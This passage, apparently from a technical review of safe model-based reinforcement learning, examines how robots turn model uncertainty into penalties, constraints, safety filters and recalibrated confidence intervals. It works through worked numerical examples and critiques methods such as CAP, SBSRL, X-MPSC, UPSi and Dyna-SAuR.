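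This guarantee requires a large penalty even in a small problem with 64 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05. There, u is about 0.89 after 100 visits to a state-action pair and about 0.09 after 10,000. At γ = 0.99, γβ is 99, so the penalty is about 88 per step after 100 visits and 8.8 after 10,000, although the real cost of a step is at most 1. If the limit is an average cost of 0.1 per step, the penalty alone exceeds it until the agent has visited every pair on its route about 78 million times. Extending the guarantee to 30 rounds raises u after 100 visits to 1.03, which is higher than any possible error.

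Part of this excess comes from β, which is set as if every error could lead to permanent harm. The rest comes from u, which is set as if any of the 64 states could follow any action. In a gridworld where 20% of moves go in a random direction, only about four cells can follow. After 100 visits, the model's typical error would be about 0.04, less than a twentieth of the bound. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty is so cautious that there may be no policy that satisfies the limit, and they replace it with κ/√n(s, a), where κ is an adjustable weight.

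### Adjusting the penalty weight during training

The right weight for an uncertainty penalty differs between tasks. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) tested a range of penalty weights on disagreement in a world-model planner. On three of four tasks, some penalty increased the success rate, in one case by about 11% in relative terms. On the fourth, every penalty tested lowered it. Success is not the same as safety, but penalties can also fail to improve safety. Wang (2026) reports a case in *Learning from World Feedback* where collisions rose from 26% to 34% with uncertainty penalties.

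CAP adjusts κ by trial and error. After each episode in the real environment, it compares the cost of the episode with the limit and sets

κ ← κ + α · (measured cost − C)

where α is a small step size and κ cannot fall below zero. Suppose κ is 1.0, α is 0.01 and the limit is 10. An episode that costs 30 raises κ to 1.2, so the next policy is more careful. An episode that costs 5 lowers κ by 0.05. Ma and colleagues borrow the rule from control engineering, where similar rules keep a room at a set temperature.

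The rule raises κ only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so it doesn't protect against the first accident. It also lowers κ whenever the cost is below the limit, which steers the agent towards using up its whole allowance. If the limit is zero, the measured cost can never be below it, so the rule can never lower κ.

The rule can also adjust κ in the wrong direction when failures are rare but severe. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, below a limit of 25. Under CAP's rule, each harmless episode would lower κ by 25α and each bad one would raise it by 75α. On average, κ would fall by 15α per episode, so the agent would become less cautious.

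### How CAP performed

Ma and colleagues first tested CAP in 100 random gridworlds, each with 64 cells, four actions and a 20% chance of slipping. Training lasted 30 rounds of 500 steps. None of CAP's policies exceeded the cost limit, and its average return was 0.494. Without a penalty, the average return was similar, at 0.50, but about 10 of the 30 policies per gridworld exceeded the limit. With fixed penalty weights, between 0.7 and 6 policies per gridworld exceeded the limit, and returns were lower because the same weight was too weak in some gridworlds and too strong in others.

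Ma and colleagues see this as confirmation of their theory, but the experiment used the adjustable κ/√n. The guaranteed formula has about 8.9 in place of κ, even before multiplying by γβ, while the fixed weights they tested were at most 0.1. The result therefore shows that a much weaker penalty can be enough in small random problems. The count of zero is also hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that the first round's unusually high return may occur because the first policy exceeds the limit.

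For larger problems, CAP has no visit counts and uses heuristics for u. When the agent observes the state directly, u is the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member outputs, as in MOPO. When the agent receives images, u is the variance among five small networks' predictions of the next latent state. Neither heuristic is a proven upper bound on the model's error, so the theorem no longer applies.

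The planner weakens the guarantee further. In the version without images, it samples 500 action sequences of 30 steps each and calculates their penalised costs. It keeps the 50 sequences with the highest reward among those within the cost limit, samples new sequences similar to them, and repeats this five times. If fewer than 50 sequences are within the limit, it keeps the 50 with the lowest cost instead, so the robot acts even when the planner finds no acceptable plan.

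One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose cost is its speed, with the limit set at half the speed of an unconstrained expert. CAP exceeded the limit in an average of 1.7 of its 100 training episodes. Three model-free methods, which learn without a dynamics model, exceeded it in 108, 203 and 378 of 1,000 episodes. The method with 378 ignores costs, so the other two are the fairer comparison. CAP's final return was 1,456, similar to their 1,437 and 1,591. None of the three model-free methods exceeded the limit in their first 100 episodes, because they had not yet learned to run fast enough, so CAP's advantage is that it learned to run well with few violations.

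The other test was Car-Racing, where the agent sees only an image from above and must never skid. CAP skidded in 93.3 of 200 training episodes. FOCOPS, the best of the other methods on this task, skidded in 172 of its first 200 episodes and had a lower return. Another method stopped skidding after about 100 episodes, but only because it had learned to stand still.

The comparison with fixed weights shows what adjusting κ achieved:

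| Penalty weight κ | HalfCheetah return | Episodes over the limit (of 100) | Car-Racing return | Episodes over the limit (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 184.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 149.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 30.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| Adjusted during training | 1,456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93.3 |

A fixed weight of κ = 1 was safer than the adjusted weight on both tasks but earned less reward. In HalfCheetah, CAP ended with a cost of 144 against a limit of 152, as expected, since its rule lowers κ until the cost is close to the limit. CAP also started this task at κ = 1, which was already a good value, so the test does not show whether the rule can recover from a bad start. In Car-Racing, CAP started at κ = 0.1, and many of its 93 violations may have occurred while κ was still rising.

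### A penalty for continuous states

Visit counts are useless when the state consists of continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, because the robot never returns to exactly the same state. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove a similar bound for this case. They assume that the true next state always lies within b standard deviations of the model's prediction, apart from random noise, where the standard deviation σ measures epistemic uncertainty. If the model is calibrated in this sense, adding λσ to the cost gives an upper bound on the real cost, with

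λ = c̄ · γ/(1−γ) · (1 + √m) · b / σ_noise

Here m is the number of quantities in the state, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise, and c̄ is an upper bound on the cost per step.

This weight is also very large. For a robot with four state variables, b = 2, noise of 0.1, c̄ = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 5,940, so an uncertainty of only 0.001 adds 5.9 to the cost of each step. Less noise makes the penalty larger, because two narrow distributions barely overlap even if their centres are close, and under the lemma that is a large error.

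The SOOPER algorithm starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, for example one trained in a simulator. It uses the penalised cost to estimate this policy's future cost from the current situation. The learning policy acts as long as the cost so far plus this estimate is below the limit; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. During training in the model, SOOPER also gives the learning policy a bonus for uncertainty, so that it collects data where the model is uncertain. CAP has no such bonus, and a penalty alone can keep an agent away from a safe region forever, because the agent never collects the data that would show the region is safe.

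In experiments, Wendl and colleagues used the standard deviation across an ensemble as σ, which is not guaranteed to be calibrated as the proof requires. SOOPER still stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, it earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and satisfied the constraint in all five repetitions. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods are often still too conservative. They instead require a policy to meet the limit in each of several sampled models.

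### Uncertainty about the cost itself

All these penalties start from errors in the dynamics model, but some of those errors, such as those made on a rug in the middle of an empty floor, don't affect cost. An alternative is to estimate the uncertainty of the predicted cost directly. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Uncertain Safety Critic, and a shorter version (2026) reports the same main results.

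A safety critic is a network that estimates the total future cost of taking an action in a state. It learns from experience and needs no dynamics model. An earlier method, the conservative safety critic, raises these estimates because underestimating cost is dangerous. According to Bethell and colleagues, this can make nearly everything look equally dangerous, so the policy stops learning which actions are safer.

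The Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the caution where the critic is unsure. It computes

u(s, a) = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g

where g lists how much the cost estimate for (s, a) would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly, and gᵢ is the same list for each example i in the current batch of training data. The term δI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. If many examples depend on the same weights in the same way, they pin down the estimate and u is small. If few do, u is large. The method multiplies the upward push by log(1 + u), and doubles it where the estimated cost is above average.

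This alone would make the robot avoid unfamiliar places forever. The method therefore trains the critic's predictions for the most uncertain examples towards an average of the costs at nearby points, with closer points counting for more. This works if cost changes smoothly. But if the robot has only driven on either side of a thin post, averaging the costs from the two sides wrongly assigns a low cost to the space between them.

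In a navigation task with 20 hazards, the critic's cost map matched the true hazard boundaries much better than those of an ordinary safety critic and a conservative one. The error in its slopes, which the policy uses to determine which way is safer, was 0.10, compared with 0.58 and 1.95 for the other two. Prediction errors also mostly increased with the estimated uncertainty. Bethell and colleagues therefore call the estimates well calibrated, but this trend only shows that they rank errors correctly, not that their sizes are right, since doubling every estimate would leave the ranking unchanged.

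The method improved safety less than the headline figure of about 40% fewer violations suggests, because that figure compares it with an agent that has no safety mechanism, on a task where the robot must press the right button. The method's average cost during training on this task was 6.0, compared with 9.5 for the unprotected agent and 5.6 for the conservative critic. It earned a higher reward than the conservative critic, 6.4 instead of 5.5.

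After training, Bethell and colleagues ran each policy ten times per task. The Uncertain Safety Critic completed all the navigation, button and robot-arm tasks every time, while the conservative critic failed in 20% to 30% of the runs on the two button tasks. But the Uncertain Safety Critic's average cost exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks. On the navigation task with 20 hazards, where its cost map had been very accurate, the cost was 20.3 against a limit of 5.

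## How is uncertainty turned into a constraint?

A constraint rules out an unsafe action regardless of its reward, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty for uncertainty. Researchers build such constraints in four main ways. Three require the agent to be safe at the worst value in a confidence interval, in all of several sampled models, or throughout a tube of possible future states. The fourth requires the agent to stay where the model's uncertainty is below a cap.

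### The worst value in an interval

Suppose the robot's model predicts a quantity that must stay above zero, such as the clearance from a chair. Let μ be the prediction, σ its epistemic standard deviation, and β the number of standard deviations the designer wants to allow for. The robot may take an action only if the worst value in the interval μ ± βσ is safe:

μ − βσ > 0

If the predicted clearance is 0.30 m, σ is 0.08 m and β is 2, the worst value is 0.14 m and the robot may pass. But if the model's errors near this chair have a standard deviation of 0.16 m, the worst value is −0.02 m and the robot should not have been allowed to pass. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of hitting the chair is about 1 in 33, not the 1 in 11,000 implied by the model's σ. The calculation can't reveal this mistake, because σ is its only information about the model's errors.

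Early versions of this constraint used Gaussian processes. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) uses confidence intervals to find a region from which a policy provably returns to a stable state, and enlarges the region by collecting data inside it. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller and colleagues, 2018) computes such intervals several steps ahead and corrects any action that might be unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) cites both as evidence that methods with formal guarantees are often limited to systems with few state variables.

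For Gaussian processes, a theorem gives a value of β that is large enough. In the form that Vignola and colleagues use, the real dynamics lie within β standard deviations of the prediction everywhere and in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

β = B + √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(m/δ)) )

Here m is the number of state variables, B is a known bound on how much the real dynamics deviate from the designer's initial model, and γ (not the discount factor here) measures how much the observations could reveal about the dynamics. With B = 1, γ = 10, m = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is about 6.5. The worst clearance from the chair is then −0.22 m, so the robot must reject an action it would accept at β = 2. No comparable theorem exists for neural network ensembles, so their designers choose β from experience.

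Checking one quantity at one step is easy, but a limit on the expected cost of a whole run is harder to check because it must hold for the worst dynamics function that fits inside the intervals. There are infinitely many such functions, and in general no algorithm can search them all.

### The same limit in several sampled models

A designer can instead sample a few plausible models and require the policy to meet the limit in each. LAMBDA, which Yarden As and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), samples several world models and applies the cost limit to the highest cost that any of them predicts. Vignola and colleagues object that such approximations to the worst case lose its theoretical guarantee. Their own method, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), keeps a guarantee when the model is a Gaussian process:

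1. Before training, draw M complete dynamics functions at random from the Gaussian process. M must be large enough that at least one of them is probably within a small distance ζ of the real dynamics everywhere.
2. After each episode, clip every sampled function to the interval μ ± βσ. If the real dynamics lie inside the interval, clipping can only bring a sample closer to them.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected cost is at most C − Δ in every sampled model. C is the cost limit and Δ is a safety margin.
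4. Run this policy for one episode, update the Gaussian process, and return to step 2.

The margin is Δ = ζ·√m·T²·c̄/σ_noise, where T is the number of steps in an episode, c̄ is the highest cost per step and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise. An argument like the simulation lemma shows that a policy's real cost exceeds its cost in the close sample by at most Δ. The policy must satisfy the tightened limit, C − Δ, in every sample, so it satisfies it in the close one even if we don't know which that is. Its real cost is therefore at most (C − Δ) + Δ = C. This holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

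SBSRL also sets a lower limit on uncertainty, which requires the policy's predicted trajectory to pass through enough uncertain states for the episode to be informative. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it, and exploration ends when no safe policy can meet it. Vignola and colleagues prove that exploration ends after finitely many episodes, and that the final policy is nearly as good as any the agent could have reached through a continuous series of safe policies.

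The safety theorem assumes normally distributed noise, a known bound B, and at least one policy that is safe in every model the prior knowledge allows. It also requires many samples:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp( −m(B²/2 + φ) )

Here e^(−φ) is the chance that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of its mean. With m = 4, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and φ = 2, the robot needs about 66,000 samples, while the experiments with Gaussian processes used 30. A larger ζ reduces the number needed but increases the margin. For episodes of 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.1, ζ would have to be 0.000005 just to bring Δ down to 1, and with ζ that small, φ would be far above 2.

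A small sample can easily miss a danger. If a policy is unsafe in a fifth of the plausible models, five independent samples all make it look safe with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third of the time. Fourteen samples bring this below 5%. If the policy is unsafe in only 1% of the models, even 30 samples miss the danger 74% of the time. Optimisation adds to the risk. If the robot compares ten policies, each unsafe in a different fifth of the models, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes all five samples is 98%. The theorem avoids this problem because a sample close to the real dynamics exposes any unsafe policy.

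In experiments with small samples, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode and earned nearly optimal returns on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that applied the limit only to the average prediction exceeded it on both tasks. The theorem does not cover the main experiments, because they drew a fresh random deviation at each step instead of following complete sampled functions. A separate test with complete functions also had no violations.

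For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five networks and treat each member as one sampled model. This version has no guarantee, because no member is sure to be close to the real dynamics. It still stayed within the limit in all 25 runs on each of five simulated tasks. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind some tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact. The car first learned from 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes of driving with a safe but mediocre policy. Over the next 75 episodes it earned more reward than that policy and kept its cost within the limit, while the version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. Five models may have been enough because the recorded driving had already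 ruled out most of the models in which the car would crash.

### A tube of possible futures

A robot that cannot stop at once needs to look more than one step ahead, because by the time its model predicts contact at the next step, it may be too late to brake. At each step, a predictive safety filter therefore searches for a sequence of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The sequence must keep the robot within its constraints and end in a terminal set, a region where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. For the wheeled robot, the terminal set could consist of states where it is standing still away from obstacles. The robot carries out only the first action, and the filter then searches again from the new state.

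The filter allows for uncertainty by planning with a tube, a sequence of sets meant to contain every state the robot could reach at each future step. Suppose the wheels can slip by up to 2 cm per step. If every slip is that large and goes the same way, the robot is 20 cm off course after ten steps, so the tube must extend 20 cm to each side by then. If a feedback controller corrects half of the deviation before each new slip, the tube never has to extend more than 4 cm to each side.

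Gronauer and colleagues built a filter of this kind, called ensemble model predictive safety certification (X-MPSC), from a probabilistic ensemble. It computes a separate tube for each of five networks. The noise each network predicts determines the width of its tube, and disagreement between the networks makes the tubes diverge. A single action sequence must keep all five tubes within the constraints and bring them into the terminal set. If the filter finds no such sequence, the robot follows the rest of its last successful plan.

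This keeps the robot safe as long as the real trajectory stays inside the tubes or between them. That requires accurate predictions, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption because networks predict well only where they have data. The terminal set helps because the robot must always be able to return to it within N steps and the set grows only as data accumulate.

In tests on a simulated pendulum, cart-pole, two-jointed arm and drone, X-MPSC started with 8,000 recorded steps per task, which a real system could collect in under three minutes. It violated the constraints much less often than most of the five other safe learning methods, although one of them did about as well on the drone. Adding a rough physics model with parameters 20% off cut violations by about 90%, leaving none on the pendulum and almost none on the drone. The filter handled uncertainty the same way as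 before, so this improvement probably came from better predictions. The filter usually failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case, on the arm, it failed in about 39%.

Far from the data, a network's predicted noise is arbitrary, so an X-MPSC tube can be much too narrow there. X-MPSC also has no explicit rule that keeps its plans out of such regions. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes UPSi, a filter that adds one by requiring the plan to stay where the ensemble is certain. UPSi measures certainty with Infoprop's ratio K, the share of total variance that is noise. K was 0.27 for the predictions of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres with noise of 0.1. The paper's experiments required K to be at least 0.7 or 0.9, so the robot would have to plan a different route.

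If the noise were 0.5 instead of 0.1, K would be 0.90 and the same 40 cm disagreement would pass. The harm is limited because more noise also widens the tube, which would then cover the disagreement. Averaging is a bigger problem, because UPSi compares the threshold with the average K over all state variables, and the drone has 12. If K is 1 for eleven variables and 0 for the twelfth, the average is 0.92, which passes the drone's threshold of 0.9 even though the model has learned almost nothing about the twelfth.

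Inside the certain region, UPSi merges the ensemble into one prediction and computes a single tube:

1. Start from the measured state, with a tube of zero width.
2. Use the merged prediction to find the centre of the tube at the next step.
3. Stretch or shrink the tube according to how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the state, using a linear approximation.
4. Widen the tube by the largest possible noise and by the largest possible error of the linear approximation.
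5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the planning horizon, and accept the plan only if the whole tube meets the constraints and stays in the certain region, and its end lies in the terminal set.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that this tube contains every state the robot can reach if the merged prediction is unbiased, the networks do not underestimate the noise, and the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how sharply they bend. The smoothness condition fails for a robot that can bump into a chair leg. In a cart-pole test, all 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the tube, but the researchers knew the required constants and had trained the model on plenty of data.

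The version they used during learning does not keep the guarantee. It adds up variances instead of worst cases. In the wheel-slip example, this makes the tube extend 6.3 cm to each side after ten steps instead of 20 cm. It also checks certainty only along the centre of the tube. For the drone, they sized the tube to a probability level of 40%, so by the model's estimate most states at a given step would lie outside it, although not all of those would be unsafe.

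UPSi still had fewer violations than X-MPSC on all three tasks, especially on cart-pole and the drone, and earned similar returns. The table shows, as ranges over eight repetitions, how often each filter failed to find a plan during training and what share of the policy's actions it changed after training.

| Task | No plan found, UPSi | No plan found, X-MPSC | Actions changed, UPSi | Actions changed, X-MPSC |
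|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 11–52% | 0–50% |
| Cart-pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 46–96% | 0–80% |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 81–100% | 0–39% |

UPSi changed nearly all of the drone's actions, but many of these changes may have been tiny, so the number of false alarms is unclear from the figures. Computing time is a more definite obstacle, because one search took 10 to 26 seconds on average, while the drone receives 50 observations a second.

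### A barrier instead of a plan

A control barrier function restricts actions without planning several steps ahead. It is a function h that is positive in safe states, and the constraint limits how fast it may fall:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

If h is the clearance from the chair and α is 0.2, a robot 0.5 m away must still be at least 0.4 m away after one step and 0.32 m away after two, so it has to slow down as it approaches.

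*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and subtracts a margin proportional to σ from the prediction before computing h. Here σ is the average noise the networks predict, so on an unfamiliar rug the networks could disagree widely without increasing the margin. Subtracting the margin is also cautious only for quantities that should stay high, such as clearance, whereas CAPSULE's experiments limited speed, which should stay low. With a limit of 1.0 m/s, a predicted speed of 1.05 m/s and a margin of 0.1 m/s, the published formula would give a speed of 0.95 m/s, and the action would be accepted unless the software reverses the sign.

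CAPSULE had fewer violations than three other methods on three simulated running and hopping tasks. However, it had learned its model from a million recorded steps before the comparison began, and Narava and colleagues report no test without the uncertainty margin. The result therefore supports using a barrier function with a pretrained model, but does not show that the uncertainty estimate contributed.

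### A cap on uncertainty

UPSi requires both safety and certainty when it plans each action. Dyna-SAuR, by Eisele and colleagues, trains a filter in advance to keep the robot within a region that is both safe and certain. A state and action count as certain if the entropy that Infoprop computes for the next prediction is below a fixed cap. Training alternates between the model and the world:

1. Train the ensemble on the data collected so far.
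2. Train the filter using only rollouts in the model. It earns 1 for every step that is safe and certain. If a rollout becomes unsafe or uncertain, it ends with a reward of −1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor.
3. Train the robot's policy with the filter in place, in the model and in the real environment.
4. Add the new data and start again. Better predictions enlarge the certain region, so the next filter can be less strict.

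The filter outputs a boundary that divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones, and the robot takes the allowed action closest to the one its policy proposed. Near a wall, for example, the filter might allow only accelerations below −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the robot must brake at half strength or more. A small penalty for strictness keeps the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary. A single straight boundary is exact only if the effect of an action on the next state is linear.

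Step 2 penalizes the filter as much for an uncertain prediction as for a crash. Dyna-SAuR therefore treats the unfamiliar rug in the middle of an empty floor like the top of a staircase. The robot can move onto the rug only after driving near its edge has improved the model's predictions there.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart-pole that had to reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than each of three other methods, and at most one per repetition on cart-pole. It achieved the highest return of the safe methods on cart-pole and matched the best of them on the walker. An algorithm with the same kind of model but no safety mechanism achieved higher returns on both tasks, but failed far more often. The walker's performance stopped improving early, which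 Eisele and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of enlarging the region where the model is certain when there are many state variables.

The comparison with the unprotected algorithm shows that the filter as a whole was effective, but not how much the cap contributed, because a filter trained in the same model to avoid only failures might also have prevented many of them. The paper's main ablation tests removed three other parts of the design and kept the cap.

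### Cost or constraint?

The main advantage of a constraint is that the designer does not have to guess how much reward the policy could gain by violating it. The disadvantage is that a constraint may leave no permitted action, and the robot still has to do something. Most of these methods then use a penalty instead. SBSRL's planner for Gaussian processes subtracts a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit. UPSi and CAPSULE allow violations with a large penalty, and X-MPSC does the same after N failed searches in a row. A large enough penalty makes violations rare, but the designer again has to choose its size.

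Both approaches also depend on σ being accurate. If σ is half what it should be, so are the uncertainty penalty and the safety margin. The penalty changes gradually with σ, but a small change in σ can determine whether the interval constraint is met. At a predicted clearance of 0.30 m and β = 2, the robot passes the chair if σ is 0.14 m and stops if it is 0.16 m.

If σ is too small by the same factor everywhere, a larger β or penalty weight corrects it. No single value of either can correct a σ that is accurate on the open floor but half its proper size in doorways. Doubling β would give the robot the right margin in doorways and twice the necessary margin everywhere else.

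## Can a model's stated uncertainty be corrected after training?

A designer can use data that the model did not train on to set a safety margin, instead of guessing how many standard deviations it needs. If a robot's stated 90% intervals contain only 70% of the outcomes in that data, the designer can widen all later intervals by the amount that would have brought the figure to 90%. This is called recalibration. It leaves the trained model unchanged and works with any model that outputs probabilities. But the usual methods correct only an average over the held-out data, so the intervals may still be too narrow in the few places where the robot could cause harm, which are the places that matter for a safety filter.

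### Confidence in a classifier

The best-known methods come from work on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes. Suppose a network labels camera images of a doorway as free or blocked and gives each label a confidence. To draw a reliability diagram, one groups test images with known labels into bins by the network's confidence, then plots the share the network labelled correctly in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident.

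The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of images and nₘ is the number in bin m. Suppose a model labels 1,000 images, which fall into two bins. In the first bin, which has 800 images, the model's average confidence is 95% and it labels 85% correctly. In the second, which has 200, its average confidence is 70% and it labels 75% correctly. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, or 9%. The result depends partly on the choice of bins.

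*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that deep networks had become more accurate but less calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training can reduce the loss only by making the network more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

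Their remedy, temperature scaling, uses a single number. A classifier computes a score zₖ for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, but the designer picks the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out images. If the score for "free" is 4 higher than the score for "blocked", the confidence is 98.2% at T = 1, 88.1% at T = 2 and 99.97% at T = 0.5. Changing T does not change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

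Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method with over 10,000 parameters raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the held-out images.

Newer image networks are often underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent designs on ImageNet, a large set of web photographs. Temperature scaling still worked well, reducing the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. The brain-scan classifiers in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) were also underconfident and needed temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68. By contrast, the language model Gemma 3 12B was overconfident on the two-choice questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) and needed a temperature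 of 3.3. A designer therefore has to measure whether a given model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Correcting the intervals of a dynamics model

A dynamics model predicts continuous quantities, so it has no correct or incorrect labels to count. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, count how often outcomes fall below each predicted quantile instead. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should stay below 95% of the time. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for every level p, a share p of the outcomes falls below its p-quantile. Quantile recalibration works as follows:

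1. For each held-out example, record the probability that the model gave to all values up to the actual outcome.
2. For each level p, let R(p) be the share of examples whose recorded probability is at most p.
3. Fit a curve that never decreases to these points. This is called isotonic regression.
4. In every later prediction, replace each stated probability p with R(p).

Suppose a robot's stated 90% intervals contain 70% of held-out positions, with 15% of the positions below the interval and 15% above it. If the predictions and the actual errors are both normally distributed, the map R looks like this:

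| Stated probability p | 0.45% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99.55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency R(p) | 5% | 15% | 34% | 50% | 66% | 85% | 95% |

The original interval ran from the model's predicted 5% quantile to its predicted 95% quantile. To contain 90% of outcomes, the interval has to run from the predicted 0.45% quantile to the predicted 99.55% quantile. If the model predicts a position of 1.20 m with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the multiplier on the standard deviation rises from 1.64 to 2.61, and the interval grows from 1.04–1.36 m to 0.94–1.46 m. Recalibration is thus a way to choose β from data for a safety filter that requires μ − βσ > 0.

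The map is least reliable at the extreme levels that matter most for safety. Among 1,000 held-out steps, only about one outcome should lie above the true 99.9% quantile, which is too few to estimate that quantile.

Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrated a neural network with dropout, which reduced its calibration error to below that of an ensemble of five networks on each of eight standard datasets. They did not recalibrate the ensemble, so the comparison does not show that recalibration can replace an ensemble. Recalibrating a simpler linear model slightly worsened its calibration on two of the eight datasets.

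*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simpler correction that multiplies every standard deviation σ by the same factor s. The best factor on held-out data is the square root of the average of (error/σ)², which would be about 1.59 in the example above. In the paper's tests, this correction worked about as well as the full quantile map.

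### Recalibration inside the learning loop

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added quantile recalibration to reinforcement learning. Their procedure repeats five steps:

1. Run the agent, which plans with its current model, and add the new transitions to the data.
2. Split all the data into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the dynamics model on the training set.
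4. Fit the map R on the calibration set, with a separate map for each part of the state.
5. Use the recalibrated model for planning in the next round.

Malik and colleagues argue that planning needs calibrated predictions more than sharp ones. Sharp predictions are narrow, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Common scores for probabilistic forecasts combine calibration and sharpness, so a better calibrated model and a sharper one can have the same score. Malik and colleagues prefer the better calibrated model because a planner averages rewards over the predicted outcomes. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of leading to a good state worth 1 and a 20% chance of leading to a bad state worth −1. Its expected reward is 0.6, but a model that predicts a 60% chance of the good state gives an expected reward of 0.2. A model that predicts a 0% chance is perfectly sharp, but an agent that relies on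 it may never try the action.

They support this with a theorem. If the model is calibrated over exactly the states and actions that a policy produces in the long run, the policy's average value in the model equals its true average value. The published proof replaces the real dynamics with the model for only one step, but the result also holds for whole rollouts, because a model calibrated in this sense reproduces the policy's long-run distribution of states.

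The theorem is less useful for planning than it sounds, because a planner has to compare policies. Suppose a robot's old policy braked in half of its encounters with people and drove on in the other half. The robot never collided with anyone when it braked, but it did 10% of the time when it drove on. A model that predicts a 5% risk for both actions is calibrated on this data and correctly predicts the old policy's collision rate. But it also predicts 5% for a policy that always brakes, whose true rate is 0%, and for one that never brakes, whose true rate is 10%. A planner using this model would rate braking as no safer than driving on, and recalibration would not help, because the model is already calibrated.

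Malik and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of task. In a contextual bandit, the agent repeatedly sees a description of a situation, picks one of several options and receives a reward. They used the LinUCB algorithm, which picks the option with the highest plausible reward, calculated as the predicted reward plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The table shows the average total reward over 2,000 choices.

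| Dataset | LinUCB | Recalibrated LinUCB | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (artificial) | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Beta (artificial) | 1,176 | 1,175 | 1,202 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

LinUCB assumes that rewards depend linearly on the description. Recalibration made no difference on the artificial datasets, which Malik and colleagues expected because the assumption holds there. It helped on the four real datasets, although the mushroom results varied so much between trials that the gain there is uncertain. Even after recalibration, the agent earned at most 57% of the best possible reward on any of the four, because a linear model fits them poorly.

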